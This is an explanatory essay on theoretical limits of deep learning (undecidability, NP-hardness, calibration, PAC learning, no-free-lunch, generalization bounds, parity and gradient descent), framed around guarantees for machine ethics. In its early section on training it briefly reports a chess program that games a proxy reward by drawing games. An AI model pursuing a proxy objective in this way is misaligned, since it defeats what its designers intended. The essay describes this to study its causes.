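# Theoretical limits of deep learning in learnability, foresight and truthfulness

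## Deep learning and what it would mean to guarantee its behaviour

Deep learning is a way of making software without writing the rules for a task. Programmers choose a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and a computer adjusts the numbers until the function does well on examples. Today's chatbots are made this way. Because nobody wrote the rules, nobody can simply read them to find out what the finished function will do with an input that was not among the examples. This raises the question of what anyone can guarantee about its behaviour.

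A *guarantee* is a proved statement that a system will meet a stated standard under stated assumptions. Three guarantees would be worth having for a machine that acts among people: that it can learn any concept, that it can foresee what its actions will cause, and that it will say only true things. A *concept* here is a rule that sorts inputs into those that fit it and those that do not, such as "this action harms someone". Mathematicians have proved that several guarantees of this sort are impossible, but people often claim that the proofs show more than they do.

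### How training works

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a picture or codes for words, and passes it through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple operation to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The weights are the network's *parameters*, and a large language model has billions of them. Suppose the output is a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability that a described action harms someone. Training starts from random parameters and a set of descriptions that people have labelled "harmful" or "harmless". The *loss* measures how badly the network does on them. A common choice is the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gave to the correct label. For each description, $-\log q$ is near zero when $q$ is near 1, and very large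 when the network gave the wrong label a probability very close to 1.

*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. Calculus gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, $\nabla L$. The computer then moves all the parameters a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

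Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\eta$ for the step size. The computer repeats this update, usually with a small random batch of examples for each step, until further steps bring little improvement. The process is like walking downhill in fog, where the walker gets lower but may stop in a hollow well above the valley floor.

A network that minimises its loss may still not do what its designers wanted. LaCroix and Prince (2023), in *Deep Learning and Ethics*, describe the loss as a proxy for the true objective. Their example is a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and draws many games instead of winning them. They add that a system can also fail when the loss is well chosen, because training reached a poor solution or the examples were unrepresentative.

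A language model is a network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, averaged over a very large collection of text. Training on this loss produces a *base model*, which can continue a medical leaflet or a conspiracy theorist's forum post with equal fluency. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations that show the behaviour they want. Then they let it produce answers, have people, other models or automatic checks score them, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Truth affects this process only indirectly, through what people wrote and what the scorers rewarded. Some theorems set a lower bound on how often a base model must *hallucinate*, that is, state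 a plausible falsehood as fact.

### Why machine ethics needs all three abilities

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) describes machine ethics as the field that explores how to implement ethics in machines. LaCroix and Prince divide its methods into top-down, in which programmers write rules taken from a moral theory, and bottom-up, in which a model learns moral regularities from data. They give Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an admittedly trivial example of the top-down approach. For the bottom-up approach, they cite a system that learned people's preferences from their choices in moral dilemmas and combined those preferences into a decision, as in a vote.

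They also repeat the philosopher James Moor's scale of ethical agents. The lowest level includes any device whose actions have ethical effects. The next levels are devices with built-in safety features, agents that can apply general moral principles in context, and full agents with beliefs, free will and consciousness. The three guarantees already matter for a machine that only applies a principle such as "avoid harm", even if, as some philosophers argue, no machine can be a moral agent.

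A home-care robot with that instruction has to recognise harm and predict that this sedative, on top of the wine at dinner, will probably lead to a fall. It also has to report truthfully what it expects, so that a nurse can judge whether to overrule it. None of these abilities makes up for the lack of another. A robot with a flawless concept of harm but no foresight would hand over the sedative. If its foresight is good but its reports are unreliable, it does well until it meets a case where its concept of harm is wrong, and then nobody can catch the mistake. Writing the rules by hand doesn't remove the difficulty, because something still has to decide which cases count as harm.

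### Four kinds of limit

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort impossibility theorems by the mechanism behind them. Apart from trade-offs, where several goals cannot all reach their best value together, their categories correspond to four ways in which a guarantee can fail:

- There may be too few examples. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible inputs and $2^{1024}$ possible concepts. After 100 different labelled inputs, $2^{924}$ concepts still fit everything seen so far, and on any new input exactly half of them give "yes". The learner needs an *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer some rules to others that fit equally well. The no-free-lunch theorem is the general form of this observation.
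- The answer may take too much computation. The facts settle it, but working it out takes longer than anyone can wait.
- There may be no possible algorithm. Each case has a right answer, yet no program gives the right answer in all of them.
- The information may be absent from the data. If a record contains only the sum of two dice, a 7 could be 3 and 4 or 2 and 5, and a million further sums will not tell which. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that when different causes produce identical data, no amount of data can separate them.

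The remedies also differ. More data of the same sort will help a learner that has seen too few examples, but it will not help with the dice, which someone has to look at. Faster machines and better methods can ease a limit on computation. Where no algorithm exists, the only remedy is to change the question, for instance by accepting "don't know" as an answer.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Running the program and waiting only helps if it does finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. For over three centuries, no mathematician could tell whether it would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof of the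 theorem showed that it never does.

The problem is *undecidable*, which means that no program answers it correctly on every input. The essentials of the proof are in Alan Turing's work of 1936. If a program H always gave the right answer, we could use it to write another program, D. Given the text of any program P, D uses H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. D then loops forever if H answers that P would stop, and stops if H answers that P would run forever. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answers about it. H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist. The argument doesn't depend on how H works inside, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a program written by hand.

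Whether a program halts is undecidable for Turing's machines, which have unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and in principle one could watch it to find out which it does. But a machine with a million two-state parts has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, so in practice nobody could finish checking.

### The order of the words

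Every program that tries to solve the halting problem gets some case wrong, but there is no single case that every program gets wrong. Any given program either stops on a given input or runs forever, so one of two trivial programs, the one that always answers "stops" or the one that always answers "runs forever", is right about that case.

Theorems about learning have the same trap. "For every learner there is a concept it fails on" is weaker than "there is a concept every learner fails on". The second statement implies the first, but not the reverse. For each of the $2^{1024}$ concepts on ten features, even the hardest-looking, there is a learner that ignores its examples and always outputs that concept. It is right about that concept and wrong about every other. So the weaker statement is compatible with a learner that handles every concept people care about and fails only on ones nobody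 will ever meet.

The stronger statement is true of some concepts, though. For example, no learner whose output is a program can arrive at a correct rule for the concept "this program stops on this input". Anyone drawing conclusions about real systems therefore has to check which of the two forms a theorem takes.

### NP-hardness, and worst cases against typical ones

Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. For example, the numbers 3, 9, 14, 20 and 27 include two, 14 and 27, that add up to 41. Checking that answer takes one addition, but finding it by trying every combination can take up to 32 attempts, and each further number doubles the count. With 30 numbers there are over a billion combinations. Stenseke applies the same calculation to a salad bar with 30 ingredients, where a customer who could judge one combination per second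 would need about 34 years to be sure of the best salad. There are faster ways to solve Subset Sum than trying every combination, but no known method runs in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Subset Sum is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as conjectured, then some problems in NP have no polynomial-time method, and Subset Sum is *intractable*, meaning that it can be solved in principle but only in time that grows faster than any polynomial.

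The conjecture was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote about it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put the probability that it is true at 96%. He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% in the autumn, after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it by a point when AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The refuted hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about satisfying many small logical conditions at once, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than that, so the common remark that NP-hard problems must take exponential time is out of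 date.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that a parallel algorithm from OpenAI is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so a conjecture about how running time grows can be false without any real problem becoming easier to solve.

Problems that are hard in theory can also be manageable in practice. NP-hardness is a *worst-case result*, meaning that it describes the hardest cases in a class, which may not be typical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that programs for satisfiability problems like 3-SAT quickly solve many cases with millions of variables but fail on certain small ones. Subset Sum becomes easy if coming close to the target is good enough. Even for the halting problem, compilers and program checkers can analyse most of the programs people write.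 Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could be true while neural networks work fine on the problems anyone cares about.

Stenseke concludes from results of this kind that perfect moral machines are impossible. If a moral problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no machine can solve every instance of it both exactly and in polynomial time. This rules out only perfect performance. How often a given machine would make mistakes in a hospital ward has to be measured.

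### Calibration

A machine that cannot be certain can still state its uncertainty accurately. The usual standard is *calibration*, agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. By Dawid's definition in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, if a well-calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 30 of them.

Calibration helps people make decisions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is $p$, the average loss is $0.1(1-p)$ with an umbrella and $0.9p$ without one, so carrying one is at least as good whenever $p$ is at least 0.1. Someone who trusts a calibrated forecast can apply that rule without knowing any meteorology, and a nurse could use a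 robot's stated risk of a fall in the same way. But calibration is a modest standard. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing a day for a picnic.

According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), Schervish showed in 1985 that no algorithm can guarantee calibration in its classical form. A simple argument for this resembles Turing's. Suppose it rains whenever the forecaster announces a chance of rain below 50%, and stays dry otherwise. Then the forecasts are miscalibrated whatever the forecaster's method, because it rains on every day with a low forecast and on none with a high one.

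Looser definitions of calibration are achievable. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes one called smooth calibration, which counts nearly equal forecasts together. Suppose it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry whenever it is above. A forecaster can alternate between 49.9% and 50.1%, and it will then rain on half the days, which is close to both forecasts. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts this way, but people read predictions about themselves, and some will act to prove them wrong.

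### Which limits bind every program

The general models of computation that mathematicians devised in the 1930s, including Turing machines, can all compute exactly the same things. The Church–Turing thesis, which mathematicians accept, is that these include everything computable in principle. A neural network running on a chip is a program, and another program trained it, so undecidability limits it just as it limits hand-written rules or whatever replaces deep learning. If P ≠ NP, NP-hard problems are also intractable for all of these systems. Stenseke cites a widely accepted thesis that reasonable models of computation, including neural networks, differ in speed by at most a polynomial, so moving a problem from one to another does not make it tractable. A shortage of examples and missing information limit anything that learns from data, including people, because these limits depend on what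 the data settle, regardless of how the learner processes them.

Other limits apply only to gradient descent. A network may have parameters that compute a concept exactly but that gradient descent never reaches from a random start. A theorem showing this leaves open whether a different training method, or a programmer with a clear definition, would succeed on the same concept. This matters to anyone who proposes replacing deep learning with hand-written rules for safety. The replacement removes the risk that training stops in a poor local minimum, but the people who write the rules have also seen only a limited number of cases of harm, and undecidable questions remain undecidable.

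## How many examples a concept needs, and why no learner can learn them all

A learner that chooses from a limited set of rules, its *hypothesis class*, can do better than guess about new inputs because a modest number of examples can eliminate nearly all the bad rules. Stenseke asks, for example, how many labelled acts a machine needs before it can tell which new acts are courageous. *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct" learning), a framework introduced by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984, gives the answer for many hypothesis classes.

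### Counting the examples

Suppose a source produces cases independently at random, and some rule in the class labels all of them correctly. The learner gets $m$ labelled cases and outputs a rule. The rule's *error* is the probability that it mislabels a new case from the same source. No learner can guarantee an error of zero in general, because the sample may lack some rare kind of case or be so unrepresentative that it would mislead any learner. PAC learning therefore has two tolerances: the acceptable error, $\varepsilon$, and the acceptable probability of exceeding it, $\delta$. A class is PAC-learnable if one learner can meet any choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, for every rule in the class and every source, with $m$ growing no faster than a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

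When the class $H$ is finite, a short argument shows how many examples are enough. Call a rule bad if its error is more than $\varepsilon$. A bad rule gets one random case right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it gets all $m$ right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the probability that even one of them fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. A learner that outputs any rule that fits its examples will therefore succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m} \le \delta$, that is, if

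$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Suppose a case is described by 20 yes-or-no features, and the concept is an "and"-rule such as "harmful if the patient has drunk alcohol and is over 70 and is alone". A rule can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are $3^{20}$ rules, about 3.5 billion. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the formula gives $100 \times (21.97 + 4.61)$, or about 2,660 examples, which is about 0.25% of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. Finding a rule that fits the examples is also easy. The learner starts by requiring all 20 feature values of the first harmful case, then drops every requirement that a later harmful case doesn't meet.

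Raising confidence takes far fewer extra examples than raising accuracy. Lowering $\delta$ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 920 examples, whereas lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 multiplies the total by ten. People who label cases of harm will disagree, so perhaps no rule fits all the labels. The learner can then only aim for the best rule in the class, and the number of examples grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

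The number of examples needed depends most on the size of the class. If the class contains every concept on the 20 features, it has $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ concepts, and the formula gives about 73 million examples, roughly 70 times the number of possible inputs.

### VC dimension

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a measure that, unlike the number of rules, works for infinite classes, such as all the ways of dividing a plane with a straight line. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points "yes" or "no", some rule in the class produces that labelling. Their measure, the *VC dimension*, is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

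The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is 3. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings, and a line can produce each of them. No set of four points has this property. If the points form a four-sided figure, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, and if one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them.

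A finite number of examples is enough to PAC-learn a class of yes-or-no concepts exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. Stenseke also cites Steve Hanneke's 2016 proof that the smallest sufficient number of examples is, up to a constant factor, $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. These results don't cover how much computation the learner needs. For example, parity functions, which depend on whether an odd number of chosen features are present, can be learned from few examples but are notoriously hard for gradient descent to learn. For some more general learning problems, the usual axioms of set theory don't determine whether learning is possible.

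### The no-free-lunch theorem

If the class contains every concept on an infinite domain, it shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite and no number of examples is enough to learn it. The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows directly why learning fails in this case.

If a domain has $2m$ equally likely inputs, each labelled by a fair coin toss, then any learner that gets $m$ examples has no label for at least half of the inputs. The labels of these unseen inputs are independent of the examples, so the learner gets each one wrong with probability 1/2. Its expected error is therefore at least $\frac12 \times \frac12 = \frac14$. Since the coin tosses make all $2^{2m}$ labellings equally likely, the learner's expected error averaged over all labellings is also at least 1/4.

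An average can't be larger than every number in it, so for at least one labelling, the learner's expected error is at least 1/4. Because an error can't exceed 1, the learner must then have an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. On an infinite domain, more examples don't remove this limit, since for any $m$ we can pick $2m$ inputs and repeat the argument. With the 20 features, a learner could have 524,288 examples, half of all possible inputs, and still average at least 25% error over all concepts.

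David Wolpert's 1996 version of the no-free-lunch theorem measures accuracy only on inputs outside the examples, where every learner averages exactly 50%. Stenseke illustrates the idea with three days of weather, each sunny or rainy, which makes eight possible histories. Any forecasting method gets all three days right in exactly one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. This is because the method and its list of hits and misses together determine the weather, so each list belongs to exactly one history.

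The theorem has only the weaker form: every learner fails on some concept, but not all on the same one.

### Real data are not coin tosses

A typical concept from the coin-tossing argument would make a sedative harmful to a patient in bed 4 and harmless to the same patient in bed 5, for no reason. Nobody needs a machine that can learn such concepts. An inductive bias towards more orderly concepts makes a learner less accurate on disorderly ones but more accurate on the orderly ones people want it to learn.

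Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this reply precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Sequences of coin tosses almost never have a short description, since at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image collections and data tables far more than random labels would allow. They could therefore reject with extreme confidence the hypothesis that the labels came from anything like coin tosses.

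Goldblum and colleagues also found that networks are biased towards simple patterns. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with no spatial structure, and networks designed for photographs still performed well on them. The language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences with more complicated formulas. Even an untrained GPT-2, with random parameters, assigned higher probabilities to simple repeating sequences. The researchers conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should not influence how people build models.

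This is convincing for the datasets they tested. But people usually collect a dataset because they expect to find a pattern in it, so these datasets are not a random sample of the problems a machine might face. Whether "harmful" is simple in the relevant sense is a separate question, and the answer depends on how well human judgements reveal the values behind them.

### Networks that memorise

An inductive bias matters a great deal for neural networks because they can represent an enormous class of rules. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". They replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images with random ones. A network with 1,649,402 parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored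 9.78% on new images, about the same as blind guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, the network again reached 100% on the training images and scored 85.75% on new ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

The training settings didn't need to change, and training took only a small constant factor longer. So nothing that depends only on the network and the training method, including VC dimension, can explain why the network did well on new images in one run and badly in the other. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the traditional explanations of generalisation (good performance on new cases) fail for deep learning.

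Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts the experiment and the verdict on VC dimension, but argues that another old theory explains the results perfectly well. Before looking at the data, give each possible rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then repeat the argument for finite classes, but divide the tolerance $\delta$ among the rules according to their weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule satisfies

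$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

The weights express what Wilson calls a *soft inductive bias*, which lets the learner choose any rule but favors some over others. A natural choice is to halve a rule's weight for each additional bit in its description, so a network that compresses to a small file gets a good bound.

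At 32 bits per parameter, the CIFAR-10 network has $2^{52{,}780{,}864}$ possible settings. If they all have equal weight, the formula limits the gap between the error on new images and the error on the training images to 1,900 percentage points. A bound that allows more error than guessing is called *vacuous*. If the trained network can be compressed to 4.5 kilobytes, the bound falls to about 50 points. Lowering it to 10 points would require compressing the network to about 180 bytes. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed this far, because the labels themselves can't be compressed, so the formula gives no useful bound for it.

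Wilson shows the same behaviour in much simpler models. A 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that rises for higher powers matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial on both small and large datasets. The account explains the random-label puzzle well. It doesn't explain why gradient descent arrives at compressible networks, and Wilson doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood.

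### Bounds for language models

The formula needs an upper limit on the loss, but a language model's loss, $-\log q$, can be arbitrarily large. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by smoothing the model's predictions so that no probability comes too close to zero. They obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, including models with nearly a billion parameters, but this required extreme compression. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), these compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. That paper treats each token (a word or piece of a word), instead of each document, as a data point, which makes the sample far larger. It gives non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

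Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models whose size and amount of training data are balanced to make the best use of a given computing budget. Their generalization bounds tighten as such models grow, because the loss varies less and the parameters can be rounded more coarsely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this kind of result to post-training in which automatic checks score the answers.

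A non-vacuous bound can still be far from the measured loss. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. The bound guarantees only that the loss is no worse than choosing evenly among 29,000 of about 50,000 tokens, while the measured loss is equivalent to choosing among about 165. With 32,000 samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing and therefore vacuous. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing and a measured loss of 6.43.

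Both models are small and old, and even for them, testing on new text is far more informative than the theorem. These bounds also apply only to how well a model predicts text, not to how often it makes false statements or misjudges harm.

### When the source changes

Every guarantee so far assumes that the examples and the later cases come from the same source. *Distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it is used in, breaks this assumption. Suppose all 2,660 examples for the "and"-rule came from a home for the elderly. Every harmful case then involved someone over 70, so the learner never dropped that requirement from its rule. The rule may be perfect in the home, and the PAC guarantee is correct there, but the guarantee doesn't cover a clinic for young adults, where the rule will label every dangerous dose harmless.

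A small shift in how likely each case is between training and use can increase the error only by a limited amount. If no case is more than ten times as likely in use as in training, the error is at most ten times as large. But a case that never came up in training contributes nothing to the original error, so that error can be low even if the learner gets the case wrong.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, though the ranking of the best models hardly changed. Goldblum and colleagues show that tuning models to the old test images can explain only a little of the drop. Even if someone picked the best of 100 million models by their scores on 20,000 images, the true error would, with over 99% probability, be less than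 3.4 points above the error measured on those images. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to minor differences between the old images and the new ones. These were image classifiers from 2019 or earlier, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems, but the experiment shows that small, unintended changes in the data can lower accuracy.

Kim and Kang (2026) argue in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* that the assumption of a single source undermines PAC learning altogether. By their definition, a machine learns a probability only if its estimates converge to the true value and it can derive this convergence from axioms and recorded data. No finite record implies that future cases will resemble past ones. In their view, assuming this resemblance is circular because the assumption already contains the structure the machine was supposed to learn.

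They are right that the data can't supply this assumption. But the guarantee can still have value, because people can have other grounds for the assumption, as when a hospital knows that next month's patients will come from the same district. Their own example of successful learning is the probability of a sentence in a finite, idealised collection of text, whereas a hospital ward will always have new cases.

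### Is approximating a concept the same as learning it?

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2018) also require proof, and they answer no to the question in their title, *Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?* In their view, an agent has really learned a mathematical function only if it can answer test questions about the function's definition with correct proofs, produce the value for every natural number given unlimited time, and prove that those values are correct. Their example is the factorial, $n! = 1 \times 2 \times \dots \times n$. A pupil who has learned it can prove that the factorial of every number above 1 is even, since 2 is one of the factors. A network trained on pairs such as (4, 24) outputs numbers without proving anything about them.

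They add that if people can compute functions that no Turing machine can, then people can also learn functions that no machine can. Few computer scientists accept that premise, so their case depends on the argument about proofs.

The no-free-lunch reasoning supports part of this argument. Infinitely many functions agree with the factorial on any finite list of pairs and differ from it elsewhere, so the pairs alone can't determine which function is meant. But the claim that machines can't supply the proofs is out of date. Kim and Kang describe AI systems that prove theorems by having a language model propose a proof and a separate program check it. Current language models can also define the factorial, write a program that computes it, and prove the program correct. Bringsjord and colleagues replaced the vague idea of "understanding" with tests of this kind, so a system that passes meets their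 standard. They could object that the model learned all this from texts in which people explain factorials, but pupils also learn from such explanations.

Their standard also fits concepts outside mathematics poorly, though they say that extending it to other fields, such as creative writing, would only strengthen their case. "Harm" has no formal definition from which anyone could prove that a particular act is harmful, so even a nurse with thirty years' experience would fail the test.

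The criticism of the word "approximately" is fair. An error of 1% is an average over all cases. If one dose in 200 is lethal, a rule can call every lethal dose harmless and still have an error of only 0.5%. A proof that covers every input would rule this out, but a PAC guarantee does so only if somebody treats the lethal doses as a separate source and collects enough examples from it.

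## Whether training finds what a network could represent

The formula for finite classes applies only if the learner can find a rule that fits its examples. Finding one was easy for the "and"-rules, but neural network training relies on gradient descent alone to find one.

That leaves three separate questions about a network and a concept: whether any setting of the parameters computes the concept, whether the examples distinguish it from competing concepts, and whether training finds the right setting. Arguments about the limits of AI often fail to distinguish these questions. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) classifies well-known arguments that language models can't reach human-level language. Surprisingly many of them are claims about what a network can learn from a feasible amount of data, including some that sound like claims about what it can represent.

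An *n-gram model* can't represent the addition of two numbers of arbitrary length, however long we train it, because it predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words.

### Universal approximation

For neural networks, the *universal approximation theorem* rules out many failures of that kind. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Take any continuous function $f$ of $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. Then there is a network with a single hidden layer,

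$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\, s(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

that stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$ for every such input. Here $s$ is the simple operation that the network applies to each weighted sum, and any continuous operation works unless it is a polynomial.

The reason is simple with one input. If $s$ is a steep S-shaped curve, each hidden unit is nearly a step from 0 to 1. Subtracting a second step slightly to the right of the first leaves a narrow block, and a row of such blocks with the right heights approximates any continuous curve, like a bar chart.

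But choosing the heights requires knowing $f$ already. The theorem proves that good parameters exist but doesn't show how to find them from examples. It also sets no useful limit on $k$. With ten blocks along each of 20 inputs, the bar chart would need $10^{20}$ blocks. And the theorem doesn't cover inputs outside the stated range.

Size is less of a problem for functions that an ordinary program computes quickly. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, cite a result that if a program computes a yes-or-no function of some bits in $T$ steps, a network whose size is proportional to $T^2$ can too. So for most concepts that an efficient program could recognise, the open questions are about data and training.

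### Fitting even a tiny network can be NP-hard

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with only three units. Two hidden units each output 1 when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold, and the third unit outputs 1 when both hidden units do. Geometrically, two flat boundaries separate the inputs that produce a 1 from the rest. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any weights make this network fit a given set of labelled examples. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time training method can find fitting weights in every case where they exist.

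This result matters less in practice because it describes the worst sets of examples and fixes the size of the network. Larger networks are often easy to fit, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels showed.

### Parity functions

Parity functions show that the three questions can have different answers. Suppose each input is a list of 50 bits, each set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. Someone secretly picks ten of the 50 positions, and the label is the product of the bits in those positions, which is −1 if an odd number of them are −1 and +1 otherwise.

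A small network can represent this with ten hidden units. Unit $j$ switches on if at least $j$ of the ten secret bits are −1, and the network adds up the units' outputs with alternating signs. The total is 1 when the number of −1s is odd and 0 when it is even.

A few dozen random examples are also almost always enough to identify the secret positions. There are 10,272,278,170 ways to choose ten positions out of 50. Any wrong choice gives the right label on exactly half of all inputs, so it fits $m$ random examples with probability $2^{-m}$. After 40 examples, the chance that even one wrong choice still fits is below 1%. Finding the right choice also takes little computation. Each label shows whether the number of −1s in the secret positions is odd or even, which gives a linear equation in 50 unknowns. About 60 examples almost certainly give enough equations for a computer to find the positions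 immediately.

Gradient descent does badly all the same. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the network's output $N(x)$ and the label $F(x)$. For any one parameter, let $g(x)$ be the rate at which $N(x)$ changes as that parameter moves. Averaged over inputs, the gradient for that parameter is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[N(x)g(x)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[F(x)g(x)].$$

Only the last term depends on the secret positions, and it measures how strongly $g$ correlates with the label. The ten billion possible label functions are uncorrelated with one another. If we multiply two of them, the positions they share cancel, leaving a product of coin tosses, which averages zero. So $g$ can't correlate strongly with many of them, just as an arrow can't point along many perpendicular axes. The squares of $g$'s correlations with all ten billion functions add up to at most the average of $g^2$. If that average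 is 1, a typical correlation is no more than about 0.00001.

So the gradient is almost the same whichever ten bits matter. An average over $m$ random examples has an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so detecting the difference takes about ten billion examples. Trying every set of ten positions would be about as quick.

A rule with nine of the ten positions right and one wrong still scores exactly 50%, the same as a rule with none right, so accuracy doesn't improve as the network gets closer to the correct rule. By contrast, a network can learn the rule "harmful if the patient has drunk alcohol and is over 70 and is alone" one feature at a time. If each feature is independently present in half of cases, one case in eight is harmful overall, but one in four is harmful among patients who have drunk. A network that has learned to use only the alcohol feature therefore already predicts better than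 before, and gradient descent can build on that improvement.

### Cross-predictability

Abbe and Sandon turn this into a general measure. Draw two functions $F$ and $F'$ independently from the collection that the secret function comes from. Their *cross-predictability* is the average squared correlation between them:

$$\mathrm{CP} = \mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\left(\mathbb{E}_X\, F(X)F'(X)\right)^2$$

The cross-predictability is 1 if the collection contains only one function. For products of ten bits out of 50, the correlation is 1 when the two draws pick the same positions and 0 otherwise, so the cross-predictability is about one in ten billion.

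Their theorem concerns gradient descent that averages the gradient over $m$ fresh examples at each step and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each parameter. However anyone designs the network and its starting parameters,

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac12 + \frac{\mathrm{JF}}{\sigma}\left(\frac1m + \mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4}$$

Junk flow (JF) is the total length of the gradient steps the network would take if the labels were set by coin tosses. It measures how far training can move the network when there is nothing to learn.

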